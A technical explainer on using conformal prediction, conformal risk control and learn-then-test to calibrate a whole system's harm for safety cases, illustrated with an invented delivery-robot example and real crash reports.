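# Calibrating a system's loss directly: conformal risk control and learn-then-test as evidence for safety claims

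## Why a guarantee on one module does not bound the harm a system does

Conformal risk control and learn-then-test are statistical procedures for tuning an AI system so that a chosen measure of harm stays below a stated level. An engineer runs the finished system on cases with known outcomes, records the harm it does at different degrees of caution, and uses the results to set how cautious the system will be in service. Neither procedure needs a model of how the data are generated, and each has a proof that holds for a finite number of cases. This makes them candidates for a safety case, the structured argument a developer makes that a system is safe enough to deploy.

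Engineers typically validate a robot's modules one by one before joining them (Baral 2026, *Marginal Calibration Does Not Compose*), but reliable modules do not necessarily make a reliable robot. The reasons are easiest to see with conformal prediction, the older method that conformal risk control extends, because it gives a single module an unusually simple guarantee.

### Split conformal prediction

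Conformal prediction turns the single answer a trained model normally gives for each case into a prediction set, a range of answers meant to contain the true one. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true answer. The user chooses a tolerated error rate α, such as 1%, and the method returns sets with coverage of at least 1 − α.

The common version, split conformal prediction, dates from a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and co-authors. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set it out step by step. For a detector that locates objects on a pavement, it goes like this:

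1. Train the detector, and set aside n further cases whose true answers are known. These form the calibration set, which training must not touch.
2. Give each calibration case a score that grows with the detector's error. Here the score is the distance between the reported position of the object and its true position.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
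4. For a new case, return every answer whose score would be at most q. Here that is a disc of radius q around the reported position.

The proof assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. If the scores are exchangeable and no two of them tie, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. It therefore falls among the k lowest with probability k/(n + 1), and step 3 picks the smallest k that makes this probability at least 1 − α.

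The "+ 1" is needed to reach the target coverage. With 100 calibration cases and α = 1%, the 99th smallest score covers 99% of the calibration set but covers a new case with probability only 99/101, about 98%. The formula therefore uses the 100th score, which gives 100/101, just over 99%. With fewer than 99 cases, the required rank is larger than n, and the only valid disc is infinite. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a survey for engineers of autonomous systems, gives the general condition that n must be at least (1 − α)/α. None of this depends on the quality of the detector, and a poor one gets the same coverage as a good one but with wider discs.

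Coverage is an average over two random draws, the calibration set and the next case. Lindemann and colleagues stress that for a robot the guarantee holds on average over the calibration runs and the new run, and does not apply to an individual run. When the scores have a continuous distribution, the coverage from a particular calibration set follows a beta distribution centred close to 1 − α, which narrows as the number of calibration cases, n, grows. With 999 cases and α = 1%, about 95 calibration sets in 100 give a true miss rate between 0.5% and 1.7%.

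The coverage guarantee is also an average over different kinds of cases. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 objects are people stepping into the road and that all ten misses are among them. Coverage is still 99% overall but only 80% for those people. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) points out that a dangerous action can look acceptable when its risk is averaged with that of safer decisions.

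### A delivery robot with three modules

A robot that carries parcels along pavements and across streets might have three modules. A detector locates objects and draws a disc around each one by the method above. A motion predictor estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. A planner uses both outputs to choose a path and a speed. Delivery robots already work in cities, and sometimes they crash. Two of them smashed the glass of Chicago bus shelters within days of each other in March 2026, without injuring anyone, according to Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*.

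Suppose each mission puts one object before the detector, and the detector's coverage is 99%. Over 1,000 missions, about 10 objects will lie outside the detector's disc, and the planner will treat the ground under them as free. If all 10 are parked cars on the far side of the street, the robot hits none of them, but if they are people stepping out from behind a van, it may hit all 10. Collisions can also happen in the other 990 missions, where the disc contains the object. If the planner brakes late in five of them, the robot hits five more people. The same coverage is therefore compatible with 0, 10 or 15 collisions, and the detector's calibration data cannot be used to tell these outcomes apart.

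Coverage bounds how often one module is wrong, whereas a claim about a hazard concerns how often the whole robot hurts someone. Deriving the rate of harm from the module's error rate requires facts about the traffic, the other modules and the planner's reactions, which the detector's calibration set does not contain. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (Deglurkar, Shen et al., 2024) makes the more general point that a module's measure of uncertainty gets its meaning from how the rest of the system uses it.

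### Where the gap comes from

One reason is that some misses are more dangerous than others. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) compares a parked car 50 m away in an adjacent lane with a vehicle 10 m straight ahead on a collision course. Missing either one lowers a detector's recall, the share of real objects it finds, by the same amount. An experiment in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) deleted five vehicles from each driving scene, either near or distant ones. The standard detection score stayed roughly the same, while a score based on a planner's behaviour penalised missing close vehicles more heavily.

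The harm from a missed detection also depends on the planner, so changing the planner changes the harm while the detector's coverage stays the same. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) considers two cars that approach a stationary obstacle at 14 m/s. The first is tuned for comfort, brakes at no more than 4 m/s² and needs about 30 m to stop. The second can brake at 6 m/s² and needs about 20 m. For the first car, the worst miss is at 30 m, because it would hit an obstacle at 20 or 25 m even after detecting it. The second car could stop for an obstacle at 25 m, so a miss at that distance becomes harmful.

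One repair is to count only the misses that matter. This helps in design but is weaker as evidence for a bound, since any filter that picks out those misses only approximates the rest of the system. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) defines a perception error as safety-relevant if and only if it changes the planner's safety decision. *The missing link* (2021), on safety cases for automated driving, restricts the argument to hazardous misperceptions, of which a miss within 20 m might be an example. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022), Corso, Katz and colleagues trained a vision system for aircraft with extra weight on errors that endanger the whole flight, and cut collision risk by 37% against a baseline. Kaul and colleagues rated errors by the braking or steering they would require and found 65% to 93% of them below the critical thresholds. But their filter has no map, and on one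 dataset roughly 90% of the missed cars it rated critical for braking were off the vehicle's path. They recommend the scores for screening only.

Filtering misses does not address harm that occurs without a miss. In March 2018 an automated test vehicle operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, as reported by Fortune (2018), the radar and lidar registered her about six seconds before impact. The software classed her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. It recognised the need for emergency braking only 1.3 seconds before impact, and automatic braking was switched off. It had also predicted her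 path wrongly, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. A count of the objects that the sensors detected would include her.

A system may harm people its detector had no reason to look for. On 26 October 2026 a delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, the bus struck the robot, and standing passengers fell. The transport company reported up to nine injured, according to *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in the case database The Machine Record. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) also gives the figure of nine. Starship, the operator, blamed a misread signal. The injured were inside the bus, so a count of missed obstacles would not include them.

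Errors from different modules also combine. Baral simulated an obstacle whose position and speed come from two modules, each perfectly calibrated, and forecast where it would be three seconds later. The forecast error has a standard deviation of 0.67 m if the two modules' errors are independent and 0.88 m if their correlation is 0.9, and neither module's calibration shows which case holds. When the correlation was 0.9, a planner that assumed independence got 95% intervals that covered the obstacle 86.5% of the time. In a simulated crossing, it had 39.7 collisions per 10,000 trials, against 8.7 for a planner given the correlation. Baral also proves that no rule based only on the two modules' separate error distributions can be calibrated for both cases.

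Knowing the correlation does not bound the harm either. Baral's informed planner had forecasts with 95% coverage at every correlation in the study, but its collisions per 10,000 trials rose from 8.7 at a correlation of +0.9 to 25.7 at zero and 164 at −0.9. The narrower forecasts at −0.9 presumably let it drive on when it would otherwise have stopped, since it spent less than half as many steps waiting there as at +0.9. The study is small, simulating two modules with bell-shaped errors, and Baral claims only that it establishes the mechanism.

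The most awkward source of the gap is that the planner selects the cases in which the system acts. Conformal coverage holds for a case drawn at random, but a planner searches for the path that scores best on its objective among those the learned model accepts, so it may pick one that the model wrongly treats as clear. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves how large the gap can be, using a construction in which a decision is a point (u, v) in a unit square. The true rule is u + v ≤ 1, but the learned rule is only v ≤ 1, so the model's error at any point equals u. A conformal margin q tightens the learned rule to v ≤ 1 − q and has exactly the promised coverage on random points. The optimiser always raises v to that limit and then, depending on its objective, picks either u = 0, where the true rule holds, or u = 1, where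 it fails. Changing the mix of objectives can therefore make the share of bad decisions anything from 0 to 100% without changing the coverage. In the paper's experiments, a margin that covered about 90% of random inputs covered as few as 17% of the decisions that the optimiser returned.

Designers can sometimes, however, extend a module's guarantee to the whole system. Lindemann and colleagues give an example in which a robot must come within 0.6 m of two locations that it knows only from noisy sensors. The planner aims to come within 0.6 m minus the calibrated bound on sensor error, so the robot meets the requirement with the same 95% probability that the bound holds. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) does something similar for a robot that navigates new environments with learned perception. The conditions are strict. Coverage must hold for every object throughout a mission, on data that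 reflect the robot's own movements, and the planner must always be able to keep clear of the discs, which a robot that brakes late cannot do. The resulting bound also treats every miss as a collision. For the delivery robot, it would allow 10 collisions in 1,000 missions whether the missed objects were parked cars or people.

### Calibrating the outcome

The alternative is to leave the modules as they are and tune one setting of the whole system against the harm it does. For the delivery robot, the setting might be the distance it keeps from every disc. An engineer runs complete missions at several distances, records the harm in each as a number, and uses those records to choose the distance. Misses that do no harm then add nothing to the loss, while late braking, correlated errors and the planner's tendency to choose gaps all count if they occur in the calibration missions. *What Must a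 Model Tell a Planner* (2026) partly does this. It uses 100 calibration robots to tune the safety margin of a planner for damaged robots, but the loss it controls concerns the planner's selection, not the physical probability that a robot falls or fails its mission. Thind and colleagues calibrate on the decisions their optimiser returns instead of on random points.

Conformal risk control picks the least cautious setting whose average harm over the calibration missions, after a small correction, is no more than the user accepts. This bounds the expected harm on the next mission. Learn-then-test starts from the assumption that every candidate setting is unsafe and keeps only those for which the calibration missions give enough evidence against that assumption, with a small, stated probability of keeping an unsafe one.

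## Defining the loss, the episode and the setting to be tuned

Before doing any statistics, an engineer who wants to calibrate the delivery robot on outcomes must decide what counts as harm, what counts as one case, which setting to adjust, and what the robot does when that setting is at its most cautious. The proofs hold for any choices that meet their conditions, so a badly chosen loss produces a valid bound on the wrong quantity.

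L_i(λ) is the system's loss in episode i at setting λ, where a larger λ means more caution. The risk R(λ) is the average of this loss over the distribution of episodes, and the user wants to keep it at or below a target level α. The main conditions that *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) puts on the loss are that it never exceeds a known ceiling B, never rises as λ grows, and is at most α at the most cautious setting. All three are harder to meet for a whole robot than for a prediction set.

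### What counts as harm

The simplest loss is an indicator, equal to 1 if the robot collides with anyone or anything during the mission and 0 otherwise. The risk is then the probability that a mission includes a collision. An auditor can easily check this loss, but it equals 1 whether a collision scratches a bumper or kills someone, and whether the mission has one collision or three.

A loss can also be a fraction. In one example, Angelopoulos and colleagues take the share of a tumour's pixels that an image model misses and hold its average at 10%. In another, the loss is the distance between the model's answer and the true label on a tree of categories, divided by the tree's depth so that it cannot exceed 1. In the tumour example, an average of 10% doesn't distinguish a model that misses a tenth of every tumour from one that misses every tenth tumour completely.

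The engineer can weight each outcome by its severity, so that a scratch counts for less than a death. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucks and buses in the United States, publishes such weights for road crashes. Its *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025) rates the health lost to a minor injury as 0.003 of a death, to a serious injury as 0.105 and to a critical injury as 0.593. A death is valued at the value of a statistical life, which the US Department of Transportation (2021), in guidance that it updates each year, puts at $14.2 million for 2025. After adding medical bills, damage and delays, FMCSA estimates the average cost, in 2023 dollars, at $49,261 for a crash without injury, $330,946 for an injury crash and $15,216,588 for a fatal one.

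Dividing these costs by the largest gives losses of about 0.003, 0.022 and 1. If an engineer then certifies that the average loss is at most 0.001 per mission, 1,000 missions could include one fatal crash, or 46 injury crashes, or 309 crashes in which nobody gets hurt. The bound alone does not distinguish between these outcomes, so whoever writes the safety case has to defend treating them as equally bad. The engineer also has to choose the ceiling B, because a mission that kills two people has a loss of 2 on this scale. Raising B requires more calibration data, while capping the loss at 1 means that the second death adds nothing to the loss.

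Severity weights also change which targets are sensible. *CHOIR* (2026) predicts a range of injury severities for crashes in Texas. Its loss is the cost of the reported injury divided by the cost of a death when the range leaves out the reported severity, and zero otherwise. Most crashes are minor, so the average loss would be only about 0.005 even if the system left out the reported severity every time. Such a system would meet a target of 1%, which is unremarkable for a collision indicator.

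An engineer who does not want to weigh different harms against each other in a single loss can use several losses with a target for each, for instance 1% for any collision and 0.01% for an injury. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that it is enough to find the setting each loss needs to meet its target and then use the most cautious of these settings. A reduction in minor damage then cannot offset an increase in deaths, but each loss must meet the three conditions separately.

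Other researchers build severity into the method. *Conformal Non-Coverage Risk Control (CNCRC)*, a 2026 paper, describes ordinary conformal prediction as "cost-blind". It weights the calibration scores by risk to bound the risk from catastrophic misses while keeping the prediction sets small enough to use. The guarantee still concerns prediction sets, so it would not cover harm done without a miss, such as late braking.

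An expected loss can also look acceptable while its worst cases are terrible. *Conformal Risk Training* extends conformal risk control to measures sensitive to the tail of the distribution, meaning its rare, very bad outcomes. *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (2026) does so for planning and control by weighting each loss according to its rank among the possible losses. It notes that computing this directly is a burden for a real-time planner.

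### When a proxy replaces harm

Collisions are rare, so engineers are tempted to count near misses, such as every mission in which the robot comes within 0.2 m of a person. There will be more of these, and the calibration will look better supplied with data. The bound carries over to harm only if every harmful mission is also a near miss. For contact between the robot and a pedestrian that is true by definition. But had the bus in Tallinn stopped two metres short of the robot, its passengers would still have fallen, and the count of near misses would show a clean mission. The general relation is

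probability of harm ≤ probability of a near miss + probability of harm without a near miss.

Calibration on near misses bounds only the first term on the right. If harm without a near miss happens in one mission per 1,000, the robot cannot meet a 0.1% target for harm, however few near misses it has.

*CHOIR* shows how even a small value of this extra term can make a guarantee useless. Its labels come from police reports, and in a Wisconsin study that linked such reports to medical records for 120,534 crash victims, the two agreed on severity in 51% of cases. The paper therefore adds an allowance for reports that are too far from the medical truth. At an allowance of 2%, the bound is four times the average cost of a crash, which is too loose to be useful at any target. The paper instead makes a narrower claim about deaths alone, which assumes that the police record every death as a death.

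A proxy can also overstate the risk, which makes it just as uninformative. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) studied software that sorts security alerts, deciding some itself and passing the rest to an analyst. At a target of 20%, its prediction sets missed the true label on about 22% of alerts. All of those alerts went to an analyst, so the software made no wrong decisions. The paper recommends that practitioners report the rate of wrong automated decisions directly.

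The planner's own estimate of collision probability is another poor stand-in. According to *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026), several studies found that planners collided much less often than their stated probability limits implied. The estimate can also understate the risk. When a planner is very unsure where a pedestrian will go, it spreads the probability over a wide area, and the chance of a collision at any one spot can drop below the limit, so greater uncertainty can make a plan look safer.

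### What counts as one case

The guarantees from both procedures apply to the next episode, and the engineer decides what counts as an episode. Suppose a robot's camera records 10 frames a second on 20-minute missions, or 12,000 frames per mission. If an episode is a frame and the loss is 1 for any frame in which a collision begins, a risk of 0.01% allows an average of 1.2 collisions per mission. If an episode is a mission and the loss is 1 for any mission with a collision, the same risk allows a collision in an average of one mission out of 10,000.

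| Episode | What "risk at most 1%" claims | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | At most 1 frame in 100 is harmful, on average | Harm in every mission |
| Mission | At most 1 mission in 100 is harmful, on average | All the harm falling on one dangerous street |
| Robot, with its share of harmful missions as the loss | The average robot does harm in at most 1% of its missions | One robot in 100 that does harm on every mission |
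| Person, with their share of harmful encounters as the loss | The average person comes to harm in at most 1% of their encounters | One person in 100 whom the robot harms every time |

Frames from one drive are not separate cases, although their number makes them attractive to use. If a parked van hides the kerb in one frame, it probably hides it in the next fifty. Exchangeability fails because shuffling frames between drives would break up these runs. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) makes the same point about students, since two from the same class are likely to resemble each other more than two from different schools. Suppose fog blinds the robot on one day in twenty. An engineer who records a single drive on a clear day has 12,000 frames with no errors, but no data on how the robot performs in fog.

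The safest remedy is to treat the whole drive as the episode. Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, calibrate the clearance that a car keeps from other vehicles. They give each drive session one score, taken from the planning moment at which the car most overestimated its clearance. Moments within a session may depend on each other in any way, and the guarantee covers all moments in the next session at once. They ran the method on 300 sessions from the nuPlan driving dataset, but used only one planning moment from each, so the experiment did not test the rule of scoring a session by its worst moment.

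Statisticians have also found ways to use several observations from each group. The method in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* treats the groups as exchangeable and becomes ordinary split conformal prediction when each group has one member. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) relaxes the conditions on groups but assumes that a group's size does not predict its outcomes. That assumption could easily fail for drives, because heavy traffic makes a drive longer and more dangerous.

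In some applications the natural unit is a person. Maia, Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Passable for Whom?*, built a system that tells users of canes, walkers, wheelchairs and scooters whether they can get past an obstacle on a pavement. They asked 135 people about the same 50 street photographs. The loss for one person is the share of scenes that the system calls passable and the person calls impassable, with an answer of "unsure" counted as no error. Because everybody judged the same photographs, the bound covers new people on those scenes but not new pavements. The study also uses what people said about a photograph as a proxy for whether they could get past the obstacle.

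The choice of unit also fixes n. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner*, the study of damaged robots, treats the robot as the episode, so its n is 100 however many missions each robot has. Its loss is the share of missions on which the planner picks a route the robot could not reliably complete. Declined missions stay in the denominator and count as harmless. A planner that declined 80% of missions and chose badly on a quarter of the rest would therefore meet a 5% target, though most people would not call that a 5% error rate. Maia and colleagues count the same way, over all of a person's scenes.

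### Which control to tune

The setting is one number whose values run from least to most cautious. For the delivery robot, it could be the margin that the planner keeps from every disc. It could be an alarm threshold, so that the robot brakes whenever its estimate of danger exceeds that level, and a lower threshold is more cautious. Or it could be the confidence level below which the robot calls a remote operator. Maia and colleagues tune a setting of this last kind. When their system's confidence in "passable" or "blocked" is below a threshold, it answers "depends on you" and leaves the decision to the user.

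The setting to be tuned has to affect the harm. If the robot hits people mostly because it brakes late, a wider margin gives it more room, whereas requiring it to consult an operator about unfamiliar objects may change nothing. An engineer can check whether a setting affects the harm on development missions, before using the calibration set.

Everything else must then stay fixed. Chang and Ahmed list what they freeze before calibration: how the planner generates candidate paths, which ones it may consider, how it predicts other vehicles, how it ranks the candidates, and its fallback behaviour. Their proof requires the engineer to choose all of this without looking at calibration outcomes. If an engineer studies the collisions in the calibration set, patches the planner to avoid them, and recalibrates on the same missions, those missions are now easier for the robot than new ones, and the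 proof no longer applies.

### What happens at the cautious end

When the calibration data support no ordinary setting, the procedure returns the fallback, which is the most cautious setting. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which generates controllers from written requirements, restates the condition that makes this valid, which is that the fallback's loss must be at most α in every case, not just on average. If the loss is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, the fallback must never collide for any target below 100%. A severity-weighted loss can allow some minor harm, since a minor injury with a loss of 0.003 is within a 1% target.

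Stopping is not always a safe fallback. If a robot halts halfway across a street, the driver behind may brake or swerve. Excessive caution can cause such halts when no available move meets the planner's safety threshold, which robotics researchers call the freezing robot problem. Suppose that stopping on the spot leads to a collision in 0.5% of missions, that every margin is riskier still, and that the target is 0.1%. No setting meets the target, but conformal risk control still returns the fallback when nothing else passes. Its output looks the same as it would with a harmless fallback, so detecting the problem requires separate evidence about the risk of stopping.

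Declining the mission before it starts is safer, because a robot in its depot cannot hit anyone. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner* treats this as the most cautious setting and defines its loss as zero. That definition leaves out whatever happens to the parcel, which may instead be delivered by a cyclist, who can also have accidents. If the fallback is a remote operator, the loss should include the operator's mistakes, and the engineer has to measure them while giving the operator as little warning as in service. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use an existing safe policy as the reference and calibrate how far a new, untested policy may depart from it. This suits a company replacing software that has a good record, provided the record is good evidence that the software is safe.

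### Why more caution can do more harm

A larger prediction set contains the smaller one, so the chance of missing the true answer cannot rise as the set grows. Whole systems have no such nesting, so a more cautious setting can cause harm that a less cautious one avoids. For example, suppose a robot 0.55 m wide faces a gap of 1.6 m between the discs around a parked van and a lamp post. Passing through the middle leaves 0.525 m on each side. With a margin of 0.5 m, the robot drives through. With a margin of 0.6 m, it goes around the van on the carriageway, where a cyclist hits it.

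*What Must a Model Tell a Planner* includes one planner whose loss never rises as the margin widens and others whose loss can rise. The first scores a preferred route and either takes it or declines, so a wider margin can only turn accepted missions into declined ones. The others predict the outcome of every route, and a wider margin may make them switch to a route that the robot cannot complete. An engineer who wants a loss that never rises with the margin can therefore design the control so that extra caution only replaces action with a harmless fallback. The robot then gives up missions that it could have saved by taking a detour.

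In theory, the guarantee can fail badly without this condition, since Angelopoulos and colleagues construct losses that do not fall steadily, for which the expected loss under conformal risk control comes arbitrarily close to the ceiling B, whatever target the user chose. The usual repair treats each setting as if it were as bad as the worst of the more cautious ones, which can make the result more conservative. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) illustrates this with a loss that falls and then has a bump. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead relies on how little the chosen setting changes when one case is removed.

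An engineer should look at the individual missions before choosing a repair. Total collisions can fall smoothly from one margin to the next even while some missions get worse, because more missions improve.

### Why each setting needs its own run

The procedures need the loss of every calibration mission at every candidate setting, but a service log gives it only at the setting the robot used. If the robot drove with a margin of 0.5 m, the log shows where it went and who stepped aside for it. With a margin of 0.8 m, it would have taken a different path, reached the crossing a few seconds later and met different people.

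Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe this as a circular dependence. The margin determines the controller, which determines the trajectories, which supply the data for computing the margin. They show with a small example that this dependence can make a system unsafe. A system moves along a line and must not go below zero. Its learned model has the effect of the control backwards, so a push that should move the system up moves it down. During calibration, every run was safe because the controller always applied a negative push, which moved the system away from zero. A new controller then uses the error margin from those runs, although the data are accurate only for the old controller. Near zero, the new controller applies a strong positive push to keep the system safe, which drives it towards the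 boundary instead.

Logs are enough when the setting takes effect only after everything of interest has happened. In the study by Maia and colleagues, people's answers about the photographs do not depend on the system's threshold, so one round of answers gives the loss at every threshold. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner* is an intermediate case. Its simulated robots crossed each type of terrain from eight starting positions, twice each, and the study computes the result of any route by joining recorded crossings. This gives the loss at every margin without further runs, assuming that a robot arriving at the stairs after three other obstacles does as well as one that starts there. The paper leaves running complete routes on physical robots to future work.

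Replaying recorded traffic raises a similar problem. The road users in a log reacted to the vehicle that made the recording, and they follow the same paths even if the planner under test cuts in front of them. This mismatch may be small over the four-second plans that Chang and Ahmed evaluate, but it can grow over a 20-minute delivery.

The engineer therefore has to rerun each of the delivery robot's missions at each margin, in a simulator or on a test track. In a simulator, a mission can be a starting scene plus the goals and habits of everyone in it, so that the same people set out at the same moments whatever the margin. The resulting bound applies to simulated missions. To apply it to the street, the engineer must also assume that simulated sensors fail the way real ones do and that simulated pedestrians respond to a robot at 0.3 m as real ones would. The statistical proof doesn't justify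 either assumption, and people's reactions to a robot that passes too close are particularly hard to model because few recordings of them exist.

On a test track, the brakes, sensors and rain are real, but the other road users are dummies or staff who know what is coming, and the weather changes between runs. Engineers also choose the missions, so the missions are not a random sample of those driven in service. Track time is limited too, and running 999 missions of 20 minutes at each of six margins takes almost 2,000 hours of driving.

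A mission that ends without a collision at the smallest margin still needs to be rerun at the larger ones. Skipping those reruns would save most of that time, but it would assume that more caution never causes a collision, which is what the reruns are meant to check. In the example of the van and the cyclist, an engineer who stopped after the success at 0.5 m would have missed the collision at 0.6 m.

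### An invented set of 999 missions

The numbers in this example are invented. An engineer draws 999 missions at random from the robot's expected service and simulates each one at six margins. The loss is 1 if the robot collides with anyone or anything and 0 otherwise, so B = 1. At the fallback, the robot stays in its depot and a person delivers the parcel. Only the robot's collisions count, so the loss is 0 at the fallback.

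| Setting | Missions with a collision, out of 999 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 0 | 0% |
| 1.0 m | 1 | 0.10% |
| 0.8 m | 2 | 0.20% |
| 0.6 m | 4 | 0.40% |
| 0.5 m | 7 | 0.70% |
| 0.4 m | 9 | 0.90% |
| 0.3 m | 14 | 1.40% |

With this planner, a mission that fails at one margin also fails at every smaller one, so the loss never rises with caution. The seven failures at 0.5 m are thus the four from 0.6 m and three new ones, and 985 missions have no collision at any margin. The planner that swerved around the van would not produce this pattern. The zero at the fallback holds for every future mission too, because the robot does not move, whereas the single collision at 1.0 m is an observation that another 999 missions might not repeat.

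## Bounding the expected loss with conformal risk control

Conformal risk control turns a table like the one for the 999 simulated missions into a choice of margin. For each setting, the engineer adds up the losses of the calibration episodes, adds B to stand for the next episode, whose loss nobody has seen yet, and divides by n + 1 to get a corrected average. If R̂(λ) is the average loss of the n calibration episodes at setting λ, the procedure picks the smallest λ that satisfies

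(n/(n + 1)) · R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α,

or the fallback if no setting does. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss on the next episode is then at most α, provided that the calibration episodes and the next one are exchangeable and that the loss never exceeds B, never rises with λ and is at most α at the fallback in every episode.

If the setting can take any value in a range, the loss must also be right-continuous, meaning that at a setting where it drops, it already has the lower value. This condition holds automatically for a short list of candidate settings. The expectation averages over both calibration sets and the next episode, so an unlucky calibration set can still lead to a setting whose realised risk is above α.

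### Choosing the robot's margin

For the delivery robot, n = 999 and B = 1, so the corrected average is the number of collisions plus one, divided by 1,000.

| Setting | Missions with a collision, out of 999 | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 0 | 0.1% |
| 1.0 m | 1 | 0.2% |
| 0.8 m | 2 | 0.3% |
| 0.6 m | 4 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 m | 7 | 0.8% |
| 0.4 m | 9 | 1.0% |
| 0.3 m | 14 | 1.5% |

At a target of 1%, a margin of 0.3 m fails. A margin of 0.4 m just passes, because (9 + 1)/1,000 = 0.01, so the robot drives with that margin. If one more calibration mission had ended in a collision at 0.4 m, the procedure would have picked 0.5 m.

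At a target of 0.75%, the correction changes the choice. The plain average at 0.5 m is 7/999, or 0.70%, which is below the target, but the corrected average is 0.8%, so the procedure picks 0.6 m. At a target of 0.1%, only the fallback of keeping the robot in its depot passes.

The correction matters far more when the loss weights collisions by severity. Suppose 12 of the 14 collisions at 0.3 m caused no injuries and the other two did. On the scale built from FMCSA's crash costs, each crash without injury has a loss of about 0.003, and each crash with injuries about 0.022. The losses add up to 0.08, so the corrected average is (0.08 + 1)/1,000, or 0.108%. At a target of 0.2%, the procedure picks the smallest margin, 0.3 m. The 1 added for the unseen mission accounts for nearly all of the 0.108%, because no calibration mission had a fatal crash. The bound is valid, but a risk of 0.2% on this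 scale allows one fatal crash in 500 missions.

### Why the expected loss stays below the target

The proof compares the chosen setting with an oracle setting that nobody can compute. The oracle setting is the smallest λ at which the average loss over the n calibration episodes and the next episode is at most α. This setting always exists because every loss is at most α at the fallback. The argument has three steps.

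1. The expected loss at the oracle setting is at most α. The oracle setting depends on which n + 1 episodes there are but not on their order. Since the episodes are exchangeable, each of them is equally likely to be the one that comes last. The expected loss of the last episode at the oracle setting is therefore the average of the n + 1 losses there, which is at most α by definition.
2. The chosen setting is at least as cautious as the oracle setting. The procedure puts B in the place of the next episode's loss, and the true loss cannot be larger than B. Any setting that passes with B in that place would also pass with the true loss. The oracle setting is the smallest one that passes with the true loss, so it cannot be larger than the chosen setting. If nothing passes, the procedure returns the fallback, and no setting is more cautious than that.
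3. Extra caution does not raise the loss. The next episode's loss at the chosen setting is therefore no higher than its loss at the oracle setting, and the expected value of the latter is at most α.

The two settings can differ when the target is 0.75%. If the thousandth mission avoids a collision at 0.5 m, seven of the 1,000 missions (0.7%) collide at that distance, and the oracle setting is 0.5 m. If it collides, eight do (0.8%), and the oracle setting is 0.6 m. The engineer does not know which case holds and uses 0.6 m in both.

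As with split conformal prediction, the proof does not depend on how good the system is. A worse robot gets the same bound but needs a wider margin, and a bad enough robot does not operate at all.

### Split conformal prediction as a special case

Conformal risk control reduces to split conformal prediction when the loss is 1 if the prediction set misses the true answer and 0 otherwise. For the detector on the pavement, λ is the radius of the disc, and the loss is 1 when an object's score, the distance between its reported and true positions, is larger than λ. If k of the n scores are at most λ, the other n − k objects have a loss of 1 and the rule becomes (n − k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, or equivalently k ≥ (1 − α)(n + 1). The smallest passing radius is therefore the score whose rank is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up, which is the same score split conformal prediction uses.

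The robot's collision loss works the same way. A mission that fails at one margin also fails at every smaller one, so each mission's score can be the smallest margin at which the robot avoids a collision. With 999 missions and α = 1%, the required rank is 990. The robot avoids collisions in 990 missions at 0.4 m but in only 985 at 0.3 m, so the 990th smallest score is 0.4 m. Calibrating on collisions uses the same statistics as calibrating the detector, but the whole system produces the score.

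The generalisation matters for losses that can take values other than 0 and 1, such as the share of a tumour that a model misses. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that a target for such a loss usually cannot be rewritten as a coverage target.

They also show that the same rule can bound other quantities if the engineer redefines the loss. To limit how often a mission does serious damage, the engineer can set the loss to 1 when the severity-weighted loss exceeds some level and 0 otherwise, which bounds the probability of exceeding that level. To allow for uncertainty about an input, the engineer can use the highest loss over a set of variations. For example, an engineer who doubts the simulated pedestrians could run every mission with several models of how they walk and keep the highest loss. The bound then covers the next mission under the worst of those models, but not behaviour that none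 of them produces.

### How much of the risk budget the procedure uses

A procedure that always sent the robot back to its depot would also keep the expected loss below α. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that conformal risk control does not waste much more than it has to. If the loss is never negative, the episodes are independent draws from one distribution, and no particular setting has a positive probability of being a point where an episode's loss jumps, then the expected loss is at least

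α − 2B/(n + 1).

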